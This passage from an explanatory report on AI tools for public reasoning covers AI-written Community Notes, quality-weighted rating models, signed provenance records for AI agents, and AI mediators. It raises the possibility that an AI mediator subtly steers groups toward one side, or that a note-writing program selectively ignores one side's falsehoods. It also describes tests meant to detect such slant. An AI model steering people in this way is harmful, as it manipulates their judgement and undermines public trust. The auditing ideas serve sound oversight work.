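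Li and Bakker conclude that the AI notes did better across the political spectrum. However, their estimates imply a lead of about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

Community Notes is now limited mainly by the supply of ratings, and its model gives every rater equal influence on a note's quality score after adjusting for viewpoint. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving more weight to raters whose ratings track the quality estimates. On 45 million past ratings, this method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy. It also did better against simulated attacks by coordinated raters. However, there is no independent record of which notes are good, so the paper measures accuracy as closeness to an estimate from many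 ratings. The method could therefore give less weight to raters who are right but in the minority.

A remaining weakness is that raters judge notes on X one at a time. If a program that writes half of the helpful notes tended to ignore one side's falsehoods, each note it wrote could still deserve its rating. People can write the missing notes, and 30 per cent of posts with a helpful note have no AI-proposed note. X also publishes its ratings data, so outsiders could check for such a pattern. Success would mean that the notes stayed accurate and addressed falsehoods from all sides as their number grew.

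### Tracing claims to their sources

A note can correct one post, but the same claim may reappear in many others. Provenance tools record where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. The most familiar are watermarks that identify AI-generated images. *Architecting Trust* points out that these reveal little about truth, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context and an AI-edited one can be harmless.

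*Architecting Trust* proposes a fuller record. Each AI agent would carry a secure credential identifying its developer and model, and would sign what it produced. When one agent asked another for information, both would log the request, the sources and how much weight each source had in the answer. If ten articles about Ruth's town all relied on one report about Mill Road, a reader could then see that they were a single piece of evidence.

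The same records could help a government find out who wrote something, so they need strong privacy protection. They would also be incomplete, because a propagandist can use software that doesn't sign its output. Researchers could test the tools by giving people several articles that share a hidden source. The tools would succeed if people stopped counting the articles as independent evidence without becoming more suspicious of independent sources.

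Two non-profits have taken an interest in this kind of work. The Future of Life Foundation ran a fellowship in 2025 for people building AI tools for human reasoning. The research group Forethought has discussed collective epistemics in its newsletter. One reader warned there that the best AI will always cost more than most people can afford, which could leave the best checking tools to those who already have an advantage.

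### Steering, influence and uptake

An AI mediator that helps people find common ground also chooses the wording of their agreement, so it could steer them towards one side. Tessler and colleagues tested for this in their assembly and found no significant link between the side the machine's statements favoured and the direction in which groups moved. With only 200 participants, they could not have ruled out a slight slant, which would matter if a government used the same mediator for millions of people. *AI Poses Risks* suggests running several models on identical inputs and comparing the results. This would reveal a slant peculiar to one model, but not one that all the models share.

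Whoever operates such tools also gains influence. SpaceXAI runs Community Notes, makes the Grok models that write many of the notes, and operates the largest AI note writer. It has published that writer's code, uses the same public interface as its competitors, and leaves the ratings to users. These are real safeguards, but the company can change them. *AI Poses Risks* recommends that public bodies avoid depending on one supplier and keep records that auditors can inspect.

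Low uptake is a serious obstacle for any tool people have to seek out, since many prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Community Notes avoids this problem by showing notes under posts whether or not the reader wants them. A private conversation with an assistant has no equivalent place for other people's corrections. Developers could create one, for example by showing another model's answer to the same question, but they would have to test whether people read it.

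Some of the work lies outside technical research. *AI Poses Risks* proposes permanent citizens' assemblies on AI regulation and would require regulators to adopt their recommendations or publicly explain why not. *Architecting Trust* calls for "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections that libraries and universities would check and maintain. Laboratories can build software for these institutions, but they cannot fund librarians for decades or require regulators to respond.

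As of late 2026, companies run the largest of these projects, including the note programmes at X and Meta. Miller and colleagues plan a forum for comparing different AI note writers. OpenAI earlier paid ten teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, with at least 500 participants in each test. Group trials are harder to fund because they produce no product. Paying each of the 1,750 people in the smallest design above $200 for a year's participation would alone cost $350,000.
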